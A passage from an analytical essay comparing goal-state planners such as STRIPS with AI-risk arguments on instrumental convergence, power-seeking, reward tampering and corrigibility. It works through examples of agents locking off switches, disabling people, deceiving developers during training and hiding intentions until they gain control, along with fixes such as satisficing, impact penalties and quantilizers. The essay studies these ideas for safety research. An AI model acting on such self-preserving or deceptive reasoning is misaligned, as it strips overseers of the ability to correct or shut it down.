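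Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave one of the best-known examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) retells it, with an agent "tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis" turning the planet and everyone on it into computing resources. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that has been unproven since 1859.

Minsky's agent has the same kind of goal as the Logic Theorist, since it either has a proof or it doesn't. The story doesn't require a goal of maximizing anything. The agent seeks more resources because a blind search grows so quickly with each further step that a hard enough theorem can occupy any number of computers. The Logic Theorist could not have sought more computers, because none of its operators built them. To do so, Minsky's agent needs a world model that includes its own hardware and the effect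 of adding more. It doesn't need the best plan, but if a modest computer were enough for the proof, a program that accepts any working plan might never use the planet.

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins with a robot that only plays chess. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes his definition of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro models the robot on the rational agent of economics, which maximizes expected utility, and he expects it to protect its utility function from change, so its goal lasts for its whole life. That goal could be a condition to meet, such as winning today's game, or a quantity to maximize, such as the number of games won. The term "utility function" does not settle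 which, since a function with the values 1 and 0 can represent a condition.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had introduced his paperclip-making machine in 2003. The 2012 paper mentions it alongside two other machines, one that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimal places of pi "indefinitely". The paperclip machine has to "maximize the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone", which means everywhere its actions could ever have an effect. Maximizing paperclips and calculating pi have no end point, but a machine could finish counting the sand.

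The paper's general claim, **instrumental convergence**, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. This claim fits goals that are conditions to be met at least as well as goals that are quantities to be maximized. Bostrom writes that achieving these subgoals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". That wording suits a condition, which has a chance of coming true, better than a goal like "as many paperclips as possible", which has no point at which it is simply realized.

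The two-room building contains a harmless example of a subgoal shared by different goals. Suppose the robot is in room 2 and all four boxes are in room 1. Whichever box the user wants in room 2, the robot must first walk to room 1. The four goals share this subgoal because the operators that achieve them share a precondition. Similarly, if every operator required the robot to be switched on, staying on would be useful for any goal not yet reached. STRIPS would still do nothing to guard the switch, because classical planning assumes that nobody else will touch it.

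Bostrom also defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. GPS had this structure on a small scale, since the same core program worked towards whatever goal the user entered. The thesis allows for some limits. For example, a complicated goal may need more memory than a very simple mind has.

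Bostrom's agents differ from STRIPS most clearly in how long they keep a goal. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal tomorrow, so he concludes that it has a reason to prevent changes to it. As exceptions, he notes that an agent might adopt a new goal to win the trust of others, or drop part of an old one because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. STRIPS had no reason to protect its goals, because its world model described rooms, doors and boxes but not the planner or its current task.

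Whether Bostrom's argument has to assume that a machine seeks the best plan depends on the size of the machine's goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources. For a machine whose goal is to make just 32, Bostrom adds the assumptions that it maximizes expected utility and that it loses nothing by acquiring extra resources.

### Goals that training produces

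In most of these examples, a programmer writes the goal. The developers of current AI systems instead train a neural network by adjusting its numerical settings until its behaviour scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, considers what would follow if the trained network itself performed a search. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective, and represents that objective explicitly. This definition, which requires the goal to be stored separately, nearly describes GPS, except that it uses a score where GPS compares two expressions. The danger is that the network's objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

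*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) connects this idea with an experiment in a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. "Collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both conditions, so a learned goal can be wrong even when it contains no quantity to maximize.

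The experiment also shows how hard it is to determine whether a network stores a goal separately. Newell could point to the words of memory that held each goal in GPS. The game agent's behaviour in these tests doesn't settle whether it represented the end of the level as a goal or only learned a habit of moving forward.

Hubinger and his co-authors worry most about a network that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later. This requires an objective that outlasts a single task. If the network's goal expired at the end of each task, as STRIPS's did, it would have no goal left to pursue later. The network's plan only needs to be good enough to deceive its developers, not the best possible.

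### Counting the goals that favour survival

Turner and colleagues replaced the informal examples with theorems. In their model, a reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy specifies an action for every state. An optimal policy maximizes total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The agent therefore has a quantity to maximize. The theorems concern only optimal policies, which an agent could follow without storing a goal or searching, for example by reading actions from a printed list.

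Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. It can do so in six ways:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
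|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive. The ratio is the same when the goal is a condition that only one outcome meets. The agent then assigns 1 to that outcome and 0 to the others, so there are three possible goals, and two of them require survival.

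For longer problems, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging over many reward functions:

*power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]*

V(s) is the greatest discounted total that an agent can earn starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of ½, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

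The theorems show that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. "Most" here is a count of possible reward functions, but engineers do not choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what we should expect from a particular agent depends on which reward functions we think are likely, and they make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

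Their theory also covers reward functions that give 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. Such a function resembles a goal condition but gives the agent different incentives. With γ = ½, an agent that reaches the rewarded state after one step and stays there receives a total of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that arrives one step later receives only ½. PLANEX would treat both as successes and stop. The rewarded agent gains from arriving earlier and from each further step it stays, so it maximizes the discounted time for which the condition is true.

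In the later paper, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They call a decision procedure retargetable if every setting that leads it to one set of outcomes can be rearranged to lead it to another, usually larger, set. If each setting that leads to the first set has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In their Pac-Man example, n is 2 because a setting that leads to death can be rearranged to lead to either the cherry or the apple.

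A planner that accepts the first plan it finds can meet this definition. If the user of STRIPS replaces the goal "Pac-Man is dead" with "Pac-Man has the cherry", a successful plan has to keep Pac-Man alive. A procedure that chose death regardless of its settings would not be retargetable. Here, the tendency comes from STRIPS's ability to accept a new goal for every problem, which seems like a safe feature.

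The result is very general partly because it requires so little. An agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, although it does nothing to protect itself. Turner and Tadepalli also compare moving down with the four other actions in the opening position of the game Montezuma's Revenge. For an agent that considers only the immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four. This follows from dividing the actions into groups of one and four, and would be true even if moving down were the safest action. Turner and Tadepalli describe the final step, from such tendencies to real agents that take power from humanity, as speculation.

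### Reward and requests

Bengio and colleagues base their argument largely on reward maximization. In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards for its behaviour, and training adjusts it to maximize the expected sum of future rewards. They imagine an AI that has learned to expect a reward for fulfilling people's requests, as a bear learns to expect a fish for performing a trick. Each request is a condition that lasts for one task, much like a STRIPS goal, whereas the sum of rewards is a quantity that covers the system's whole future.

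A grown bear that is being trained with fish can take the fish from its trainer's hand. Similarly, an AI that understood its own computer might write a high value directly into the memory that holds its reward. Suppose it normally completes one request every hundred steps and earns 1 each time. It would earn 10 in a thousand steps, but it could record 1,000 by tampering with the memory at every step. People would probably switch it off if they noticed, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to hide its intentions until it has enough control to stop them.

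This argument requires an agent with a quantity to maximize, a lasting goal and a near-optimal plan. Bengio and colleagues call tampering "a uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximization seriously". But they note that in practice an agent "does not need to find the best plan", since several may be good enough. A system that accepted its ordinary rewards as good enough would have much less reason to tamper. They cite evidence of weak forms of tampering by advanced AI systems, but in scenarios researchers had engineered.

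The argument also assumes that a trained system keeps trying to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli mention Turner's opposing argument that reward changes a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. A dog that learns to sit for a biscuit may end up with a habit of sitting rather than a goal of getting biscuits. If Turner is right, we cannot conclude from the training method alone that a capable system would seize its reward.

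Bengio and colleagues make two other arguments that depend less on this point, because neither requires the agent to maximize a quantity. They expect a capable agent with almost any goal to adopt useful subgoals, including self-preservation. They also point out that language models learn to continue text written by people, and so may learn to imitate people's desire to survive.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines agents in a way much closer to STRIPS. A goal is a set of desired states, sometimes together with desired actions, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, and the agent can be given a choice between two sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent receives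 its goal as an input, so the goal can change from one task to the next.

The agent can do somewhat worse than the best possible agent. If the best agent reaches a goal with probability p, this one must reach it with probability at least (1 − δ)p, where δ is its permitted failure rate. For example, if p = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, a success rate of 0.72 is enough.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent this competent at sequences of up to n goals must have learned an approximate world model. An observer can recover it from the agent's choices. The observer gives the agent goals of the form "achieve X or Y", and its choice reveals which it is more likely to achieve. Enough such choices reveal the probability P that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

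*√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))*

If an action works half the time, an observer can estimate that probability to within 0.1 from the behavior of an agent that handles sequences of 51 goals as well as possible. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the estimate is within about 0.14. Agents that pursue results only one step ahead don't need a world model.

The goal here is separate, as in STRIPS, but the world model may be implicit in the agent's choices instead of written in a list that a programmer can read. The theory is about what capable agents must know, not whether they are dangerous. Richens and colleagues suggest that the recovered model could be used to check an agent's plans for safety. Their definition bears on the risk arguments because it describes a very capable agent entirely by the conditions it can bring about.

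The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Condition or quantity | Stored separately? | How long it lasts | Best plan needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS and STRIPS | Condition | Yes | One problem | No |
| Minsky's example | Condition | Not specified | One problem | No |
| Omohundro | Utility function, which can represent either | Not required | Agent's life | Roughly, since the agent approximates a maximizer |
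| Bostrom | Examples of both | Not required | Agent's life, with exceptions | For small goals |
| Hubinger and co-authors | Score, which can represent either | Yes, by definition | Beyond one task, in the worst case | No |
| Turner and colleagues | Quantity | Not required | As long as the policy | Yes |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Either | Not required | Can change with the settings | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, on tampering | Quantity, learned from requests that are conditions | Not required | Agent's life | Nearly |
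| Richens and colleagues | Condition | Yes, as an input | One problem | No |

Few of these arguments need an open-ended quantity. A more common departure from STRIPS is a goal that outlasts the task.

### The argument from consistency

Many writers on AI risk nevertheless describe advanced agents by their utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave his reasons in a 2016 talk at Stanford. MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, begins with someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. This person will pay for rides from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose, and back to Berkeley, and will then be ready to start again. To avoid such waste, a person must not have preferences that run in a circle.

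In another example, most people would take a certain $1 million over a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most would also take a 45 percent chance of $5 million over a 50 percent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first with a coin toss before it, where tails means the person gets nothing. Let u₁ be the utility of $1 million, u₅ the utility of $5 million, and 0 the utility of getting nothing. The first preference requires u₁ > 0.9u₅. The second requires 0.45u₅ > 0.5u₁, or equivalently 0.9u₅ > u₁, so no utility function satisfies both.

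Yudkowsky describes how to take money from such a person. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to switch to the chance of $5 million. If the coin lands heads, the person pays another penny to switch back to the certain million. He concludes that once agents are advanced enough to avoid most such mistakes, "they will behave as if they have coherent probability distributions and consistent utility functions". This would be true however the agent was produced, which is why he prefers using utility functions to describing any particular training technique.

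The main objection is that the conclusion rules out very little. Any robot, even one that only twitches, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of movements it makes and 0 to every other sequence. The traveller in California is consistent too if she enjoys the rides. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. To predict anything, one has to add an assumption about what the agent's utility depends on, such as cities or money. The argument from consistency doesn't supply this assumption, just as Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal did not determine how to divide outcomes into features.

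MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a stricter test. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, with utility 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. By this measure, an agent can have a stated utility function and show no sign of a goal. The highest-scoring mouse's goal is a condition, since the mouse either gets the cheese or doesn't.

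Bostrom doubts that agents would always remove their inconsistencies. If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose overall. But an agent that expects no such bookmaker, or refuses all bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of correcting them. The same reasoning applies to preferences, so Yudkowsky's conclusion is more convincing for an agent that trades with skilled opponents than for one that nobody tries to exploit.

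Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to expect a goal to be an open-ended quantity rather than a condition. A utility function with only the values 1 and 0 is consistent, and Yudkowsky's next example, a robot that has to fill a cauldron, uses exactly such a function. The argument does count against satisficing, or settling for any plan above a threshold, because a consistent robot with this function would always prefer a higher chance of success.

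### Planning or decision theory?

Like the early planners, the risk arguments distinguish a goal from the means of reaching it and derive subgoals from what a plan requires. Some also separate the goal from the search. One could read them as descendants of GPS and STRIPS, applied to far more capable machines, or as descendants of decision theory.

AI-risk arguments have closer documented links to decision theory than to goal-state planning. Omohundro relies on the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bostrom calls Omohundro's 2008 papers "pioneering" and acknowledges that his own account has the same underlying idea. Turner and colleagues cite both Omohundro and Bostrom for the hypothesis they test, and use the mathematics of Markov decision processes, which applies decision theory to sequences of choices. Bengio and colleagues also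 cite both, and draw on reinforcement learning, which uses the same mathematics. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, traces the subject to Omohundro and Bostrom, and says that on the classical view instrumental goals are "structural properties of optimisation".

There is less evidence that these arguments descend from planning research. Bostrom's paper cites nothing on GPS or STRIPS, and although the phrase "means-ends reasoning" recalls Newell and Simon, philosophers use it too. Hubinger and his co-authors separate search from objective in a way that resembles GPS, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that they took the idea from there. The clearest link is in Richens and colleagues, who cite a textbook on automated planning for the idea that the simplest goals are desired states of the world. That citation shows where a definition came from, but it doesn't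 show that any warning about AI came from planning research.

Planning may also have influenced AI-risk arguments indirectly, through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which teaches both STRIPS-style planning and expected utility. Turner and colleagues cite it for Minsky's example, Bengio and colleagues for programs that plan explicitly, and Bostrom for the value of information, a calculation from decision theory. These citations show that the writers used the book, but not that its chapters on planning shaped their arguments.

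Some of the resemblance may go back to Aristotle. Fourie explains instrumental goals using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, that certain things must be in place for a given end to come about. A STRIPS precondition has the same form. Russell and Norvig present GPS as an implementation, 2,300 years later, of Aristotle's account of deliberation, in which a person reasons back from an end to its means until they reach something they can do immediately.

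## Whether a goal that can be completed removes the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue that giving the paperclip machine a limited task is not enough to remove the risk. Their example is a task that seems about as limited as possible. The obvious case for a limited task is that STRIPS stopped once it could prove its goal condition, so a far more capable machine might also stop once its task is done.

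### The cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the cauldron overflows. Yudkowsky used the scene in the 2016 talk that MIRI transcribed. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, developed it in a 2017 talk at Google, which became MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Suppose Mickey programs the broom with this utility function:

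*U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty*

The broom predicts the expected utility of various actions and picks one that scores highly.

One fault is that the broom's utility function omits almost everything else Mickey cares about. Soares's sketch of Mickey's own utility function subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone dies. Suppose one more pail raises the probability of a full cauldron by 0.0001 and the probability of a flood by 0.01. Mickey's expected utility falls by about 0.1, but the broom's rises by 0.0001, so the broom fetches the pail.

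The other fault is that the function never makes the broom stop. If the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, Soares expects it to look for ways to become surer. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Suppose each extra pail halves the chance of failure, which starts at 0.1 percent. After ten pails, that chance is about one in a million. Every pail raises the expected utility, but it never reaches 1.

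Soares points out that the broom's utility can never exceed 1, however many pails it carries, yet it always has a reason to do more. Yudkowsky adds that it might build other brooms in case something happens to it. It would need no instinct for survival or reproduction to do this, since the extra brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely.

### A fixed number of paperclips

A similar problem arises with checking in Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make only 32 paperclips. Once the machine has made them, Bostrom writes, it could use spare resources to verify that all 32 meet the specifications and replace any that don't. It could then run a second set of tests in case the first contained a mistake, and then a third. Each set is worth much less than the one before, but the machine continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

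Bostrom returned to the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with the example of a machine whose goal is to make a million paperclips. He thinks the machine would continue after making them. In a passage quoted in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he writes that a sensible agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has not yet reached its goal, because its evidence comes from imperfect perception. He imagines the machine building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed. Asking for a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips, doesn't help, since the machine can still doubt that its total is within the range.

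PLANEX could also be wrong about whether it had reached its goal, but it didn't represent this uncertainty. Bostrom's machine assigns a probability to the goal condition being met and prefers that probability to be higher.

### How a condition becomes a maximization

The task changes when the program has to prefer whichever plan is more likely to succeed, not when the goal condition is written as a utility of 1 or 0. Soares likewise explains that the cauldron task looked limited, but that maximizing expected utility made it open-ended.

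The risk also requires uncertainty about whether a plan will work. In classical planning, every valid plan is certain to succeed, so a program that maximizes the probability of success can accept the first valid plan it finds. STRIPS could therefore have used the broom's utility function without fetching extra pails.

Soares allows for the objection that no real program finds the best plan. His broom searches only as well as its time permits, and he calls its rule "sorta-argmax", meaning a rough attempt at finding the maximum. The argument applies to any program that selects for higher probabilities and keeps searching for them while it has resources left.

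A deadline removes part of the problem. If the broom's utility depends only on whether the cauldron is full at noon, it has no reason to keep checking after noon, but it still has every reason to make extreme preparations before then. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares therefore defines a "Task" as a goal bounded in space, time, how far it can be fulfilled, and the effort it takes. He wants every subroutine to be bounded in the same way, because a program with a limited main goal could still contain an unlimited part, such as one that optimizes memory use.

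### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

Stuart Russell applies similar reasoning to the off switch. In Scientific American, he writes that a machine has an incentive to preserve its own existence because it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead. His example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee.

The following STRIPS model is an invented illustration. The robot starts in the office, switched on, and the goal condition is "coffee delivered".

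| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | Robot on, robot in office | Robot in office | Robot in kitchen |
| Take coffee | Robot on, robot in kitchen | – | Robot has coffee |
| Go to the office | Robot on, robot in kitchen | Robot in kitchen | Robot in office |
| Hand over coffee | Robot on, robot in office, robot has coffee | Robot has coffee | Coffee delivered |
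| Lock the switch | Robot on, robot in office | – | Switch locked |

The plan consists of the first four operators in order. All of them require the robot to be on, so Russell's premise is true in this model. But "robot on" is true at the start and no operator deletes it, so it is true whenever STRIPS checks a precondition and never becomes a subgoal. Locking the switch adds a fact that no goal or precondition mentions, so means-ends analysis does not select it.

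Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and that locking the switch prevents this. The four-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.9, and a five-step plan that starts by locking the switch is certain to succeed. The last rule in the table uses a value of 1 for the coffee, −0.2 for locking the switch, and 0 for each of the other steps.

| Rule | Without the lock | With the lock | Does the robot lock the switch? |
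|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the probability | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Accept any plan with a probability of at least 0.95 | Rejected | Accepted | Yes |
| Accept any plan with a probability of at least 0.85 | Accepted | Accepted | Only if it finds that plan first |
| Maximize value × probability − cost | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |

A robot can therefore lock its switch without maximizing anything, if its standard for success is high enough. With a standard of 0.85, the result depends on how the planner searches. A planner that tries shorter plans first will leave the switch alone, but the acceptance rule also permits plans that lock it.

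The incentive also depends on the world model, which must include the switch, the chance that someone will use it, and an action that prevents its use. Without the locking operator, the maximizer could reach only 0.9, and the planner that requires 0.95 would report that no plan exists.

Russell made a stronger claim in a debate with other AI researchers, quoted in the post *Fetch The Coffee!*. In his version, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. He says the best plan must include pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

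The observation is correct if pressing the button does not reduce the reward. Suppose instead that pressing it delays the coffee by one step, each step of delay reduces the reward by 1 percent, and the risk is 0.5 percent. Pressing the button gives an expected reward of 0.99 and ignoring it gives 0.995, so the best plan is to ignore it. If the risk is 2 percent, the best plan is to press it. Whether the robot is willing to harm someone then depends on whether a small risk exceeds a small loss from delay, which is a weak safeguard.

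### Putting the switch into the goal

Soares and Yudkowsky consider changing the utility function so that the broom accepts being suspended. The simplest version gives the broom a utility of 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed its suspend button, and 1 for being suspended if somebody has. If the broom expects to fill the cauldron with probability 0.9 and to suspend itself with probability 0.99, its expected utility is higher when the button is pressed, so it has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing the button or to press the button itself. If suspending itself were less likely to succeed than filling the cauldron, it would have a reason to keep Mickey away from the button.

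An improved version corrects for the difference by adding a term to the utility of being suspended. The term is the best expected score without the button minus the best expected score with it, which here is 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09. The broom now expects 0.9 either way, so it gains nothing by influencing Mickey, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. MIRI reports that the broom would act as if nobody would ever press the button. It could approve an update that deletes the button's code, or build helpers that ignore the button.

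Yudkowsky called this an open problem in 2016. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) mentions a later proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to leave some of the agent's preferences incomplete. Such an agent has no single utility function, so the usual argument for resisting shutdown, which compares expected utilities, does not apply.

### Accepting a good enough plan

Satisficing seems like the natural fix for a machine that always keeps trying to raise its probability of success. If the paperclip machine may stop at 95 percent, it doesn't need a huge computer to check for very unlikely mistakes.

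Bostrom objects, as IEET reports, that the machine may not choose a plan that people would find natural for reaching a 95 percent probability of success. A threshold excludes plans that are too likely to fail, but not plans that are harmful. Flooding the workshop passes if it has a 97 percent probability of filling the cauldron. Building a second machine that maximizes the probability also passes.

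One reply is that a planner that starts with short, ordinary plans will usually find one that meets the threshold before it considers anything extreme. This is plausible for the coffee and paperclip tasks, but less so for a task that no ordinary plan can accomplish. A designer can also combine the threshold with dont-disturb constraints, which rule out only the kinds of damage that someone thought to list.

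*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers another objection. If the goal is changed to "achieve G with probability p", the machine can never be completely certain that it has reached probability p, so it might keep checking. But this problem arises only if the machine has to be certain about its own estimate. A program can calculate a probability, compare it with 0.95 and stop. If the estimate is wrong, the program makes a mistake, but it doesn't keep checking forever.

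### Charging for effort

A designer can also subtract a penalty for each action. Suppose the broom starts with a 0.1 percent chance of failure, and each extra pail halves that chance but carries a penalty of 0.0001. The first three extra pails are worth 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125. The fourth is worth only 0.0000625, less than the penalty, so the broom stops after three.

The weight on the goal has a limited effect here. If a full cauldron is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the broom stops after thirteen extra pails. Each pail is worth half as much as the one before, so even a roughly set penalty per pail soon ends the work. A penalty is less reliable in the earlier comparison of plans A and B, because a single heavily penalised change of plan brings the whole gain, and a large enough value for the goal justifies it.

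A penalty on effort also has to count all the effort. If the broom is penalized for the pails it carries but not for those that other brooms carry, it can avoid much of the penalty by building more brooms. An action that takes little effort can also do great harm. Locking a switch or disabling a person might take less work than carrying one pail.

### Charging for impact

Yudkowsky considers subtracting a penalty for every other change to the world:

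*U = 1 − impact if the cauldron is full, −impact if it is empty*

Impact is difficult to measure. Suppose the broom is penalized for each thing its action affects. This works until its world model includes gravity, under which every movement affects every particle within reach. All actions then receive the same penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the choice.

Another measure adds up how far each variable ends up from the value it would have had if the broom had done nothing. The side-effect planners described earlier instead compare the final state with the initial one. If a janitor moves box B while the robot is working, a robot using that comparison may move it back. Under Yudkowsky's measure, the janitor's action adds no penalty, since the janitor would have moved B anyway.

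MIRI's transcript lists three ways in which this measure can fail:

- The machine may cancel the benefits of its own work. If it cures a patient's cancer, it reduces its impact by making sure the patient dies anyway.
- Some systems are chaotic, so any action will eventually change the weather completely. Since the air molecules will end up in different places whatever the machine does, it may as well rearrange them for its own purposes.
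- The machine may try to make the world look as if it had done nothing, which includes deceiving people.

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that these failures require a far more detailed world model than the planners of Klassen and colleagues had, and that those planners did reduce side effects. But a simple model can leave out serious damage, and a more detailed one adds many trivial changes that the penalty has to distinguish from serious ones. Designers can exempt the benefits they want, such as the patient's survival, but they have to list them in advance.

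### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed choosing plans partly by chance instead of searching for the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work on quantilizers, illustrates the danger of maximizing with a program that has to make money on the stock market and does so without considering whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a set of plans, each with a probability, perhaps based on how often people use that plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

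Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to fill a cauldron, and the one most likely to succeed also floods the workshop.

| Method | Chance of choosing the plan that floods the workshop |
|---|---|
| Copy a random person | 1 in 1,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10 |
| Maximizer | Certain |

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from copying people. This limit applies even to harms nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a list of constraints.

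The guarantee depends on how rare harmful plans are in the original collection. If one in a hundred plans in the coffee robot's collection locks the switch, all of those plans fall in the best tenth, because they have the highest probability of success. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then locks the switch one time in ten. If one plan in ten locked the switch, those plans would make up the entire best tenth, and the quantilizer would always lock it.

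The risk also adds up across tasks, so a 1 percent chance of disaster per task becomes a 63 percent chance over 100 tasks. A larger q is safer but brings the results closer to ordinary human performance, and for a task that people can hardly do, the collection may contain no good plans. Some critics regard a quantilizer as a maximizer with a limited budget, since choosing from the best thousandth is roughly as selective as drawing a thousand plans and taking the best. The comparison is fair, but whether the limit is useful depends on whether harmful plans make up less than a thousandth of the collection.

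### Does a goal need more resources?

The argument so far assumes that extra resources or protection would help the machine. The philosopher Sharadin questions this in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He writes that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of achieving it, we have to specify what we are comparing the action with.

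Sharadin illustrates the problem with Brett. Whatever Brett wants, cooking and eating people would promote it better than cooking and eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless those are likely to be his only options. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources may promote almost any goal better than acquiring none, but a machine will rarely have to choose between those two. Sharadin rejects the worrying claim that extreme resources would promote almost any goal better than moderate ones. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, he is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

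Soares would presumably deny that the probabilities are exactly equal. With a million dollars, a buyer could send someone to another shop if the first had just sold out. But Sharadin also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Acquiring a million dollars takes time and can go wrong, and someone who wants gum now would do better to walk to the store. He applies this distinction even to open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi. More computers would help, but an attempt to seize them might fail disastrously.

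These are good objections to the claim that a machine with almost any goal will try to acquire everything it can. They are less effective against the claim that it will try to prevent people from switching it off. In the coffee model, locking the off switch raises the probability of success from 0.9 to 1 compared with leaving it alone, so Sharadin's own comparative account gives the robot a reason to lock it.

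Sharadin also examines a different account, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal. An extra dollar doesn't make the buyer's world more like "I have a stick of gum", so acquiring the dollar doesn't promote that goal. But by the same reasoning, going to the kitchen doesn't promote "coffee delivered", so the account leaves out ordinary subgoals and describes planning poorly. He notes that its supporters usually combine it with probabilities, which brings back the comparative account.

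Sharadin asks only whether such reasons exist, and adds that any that do are probably very weak. A weak reason seldom decides what a machine does if the machine weighs drawbacks or has several goals, but even the weakest is enough when the machine maximizes the probability of a single goal and acting has no drawbacks.

### Random goals and sequences of actions

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we should expect from a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we know nothing about her desires. He supposes that they are selected at random from all possible desires. As Clark reports, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely than chance to keep her desires unchanged and to make choices that leave her more choices later. But he concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to her promoting her own survival.

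One of Gallow's results is that, for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. His critics reply that instrumental convergence concerns early actions that put an agent in a better position for later ones. Gallow does discuss sequences of actions, but his critics object that comparing two whole sequences doesn't show how many of the best ones begin in the same way.

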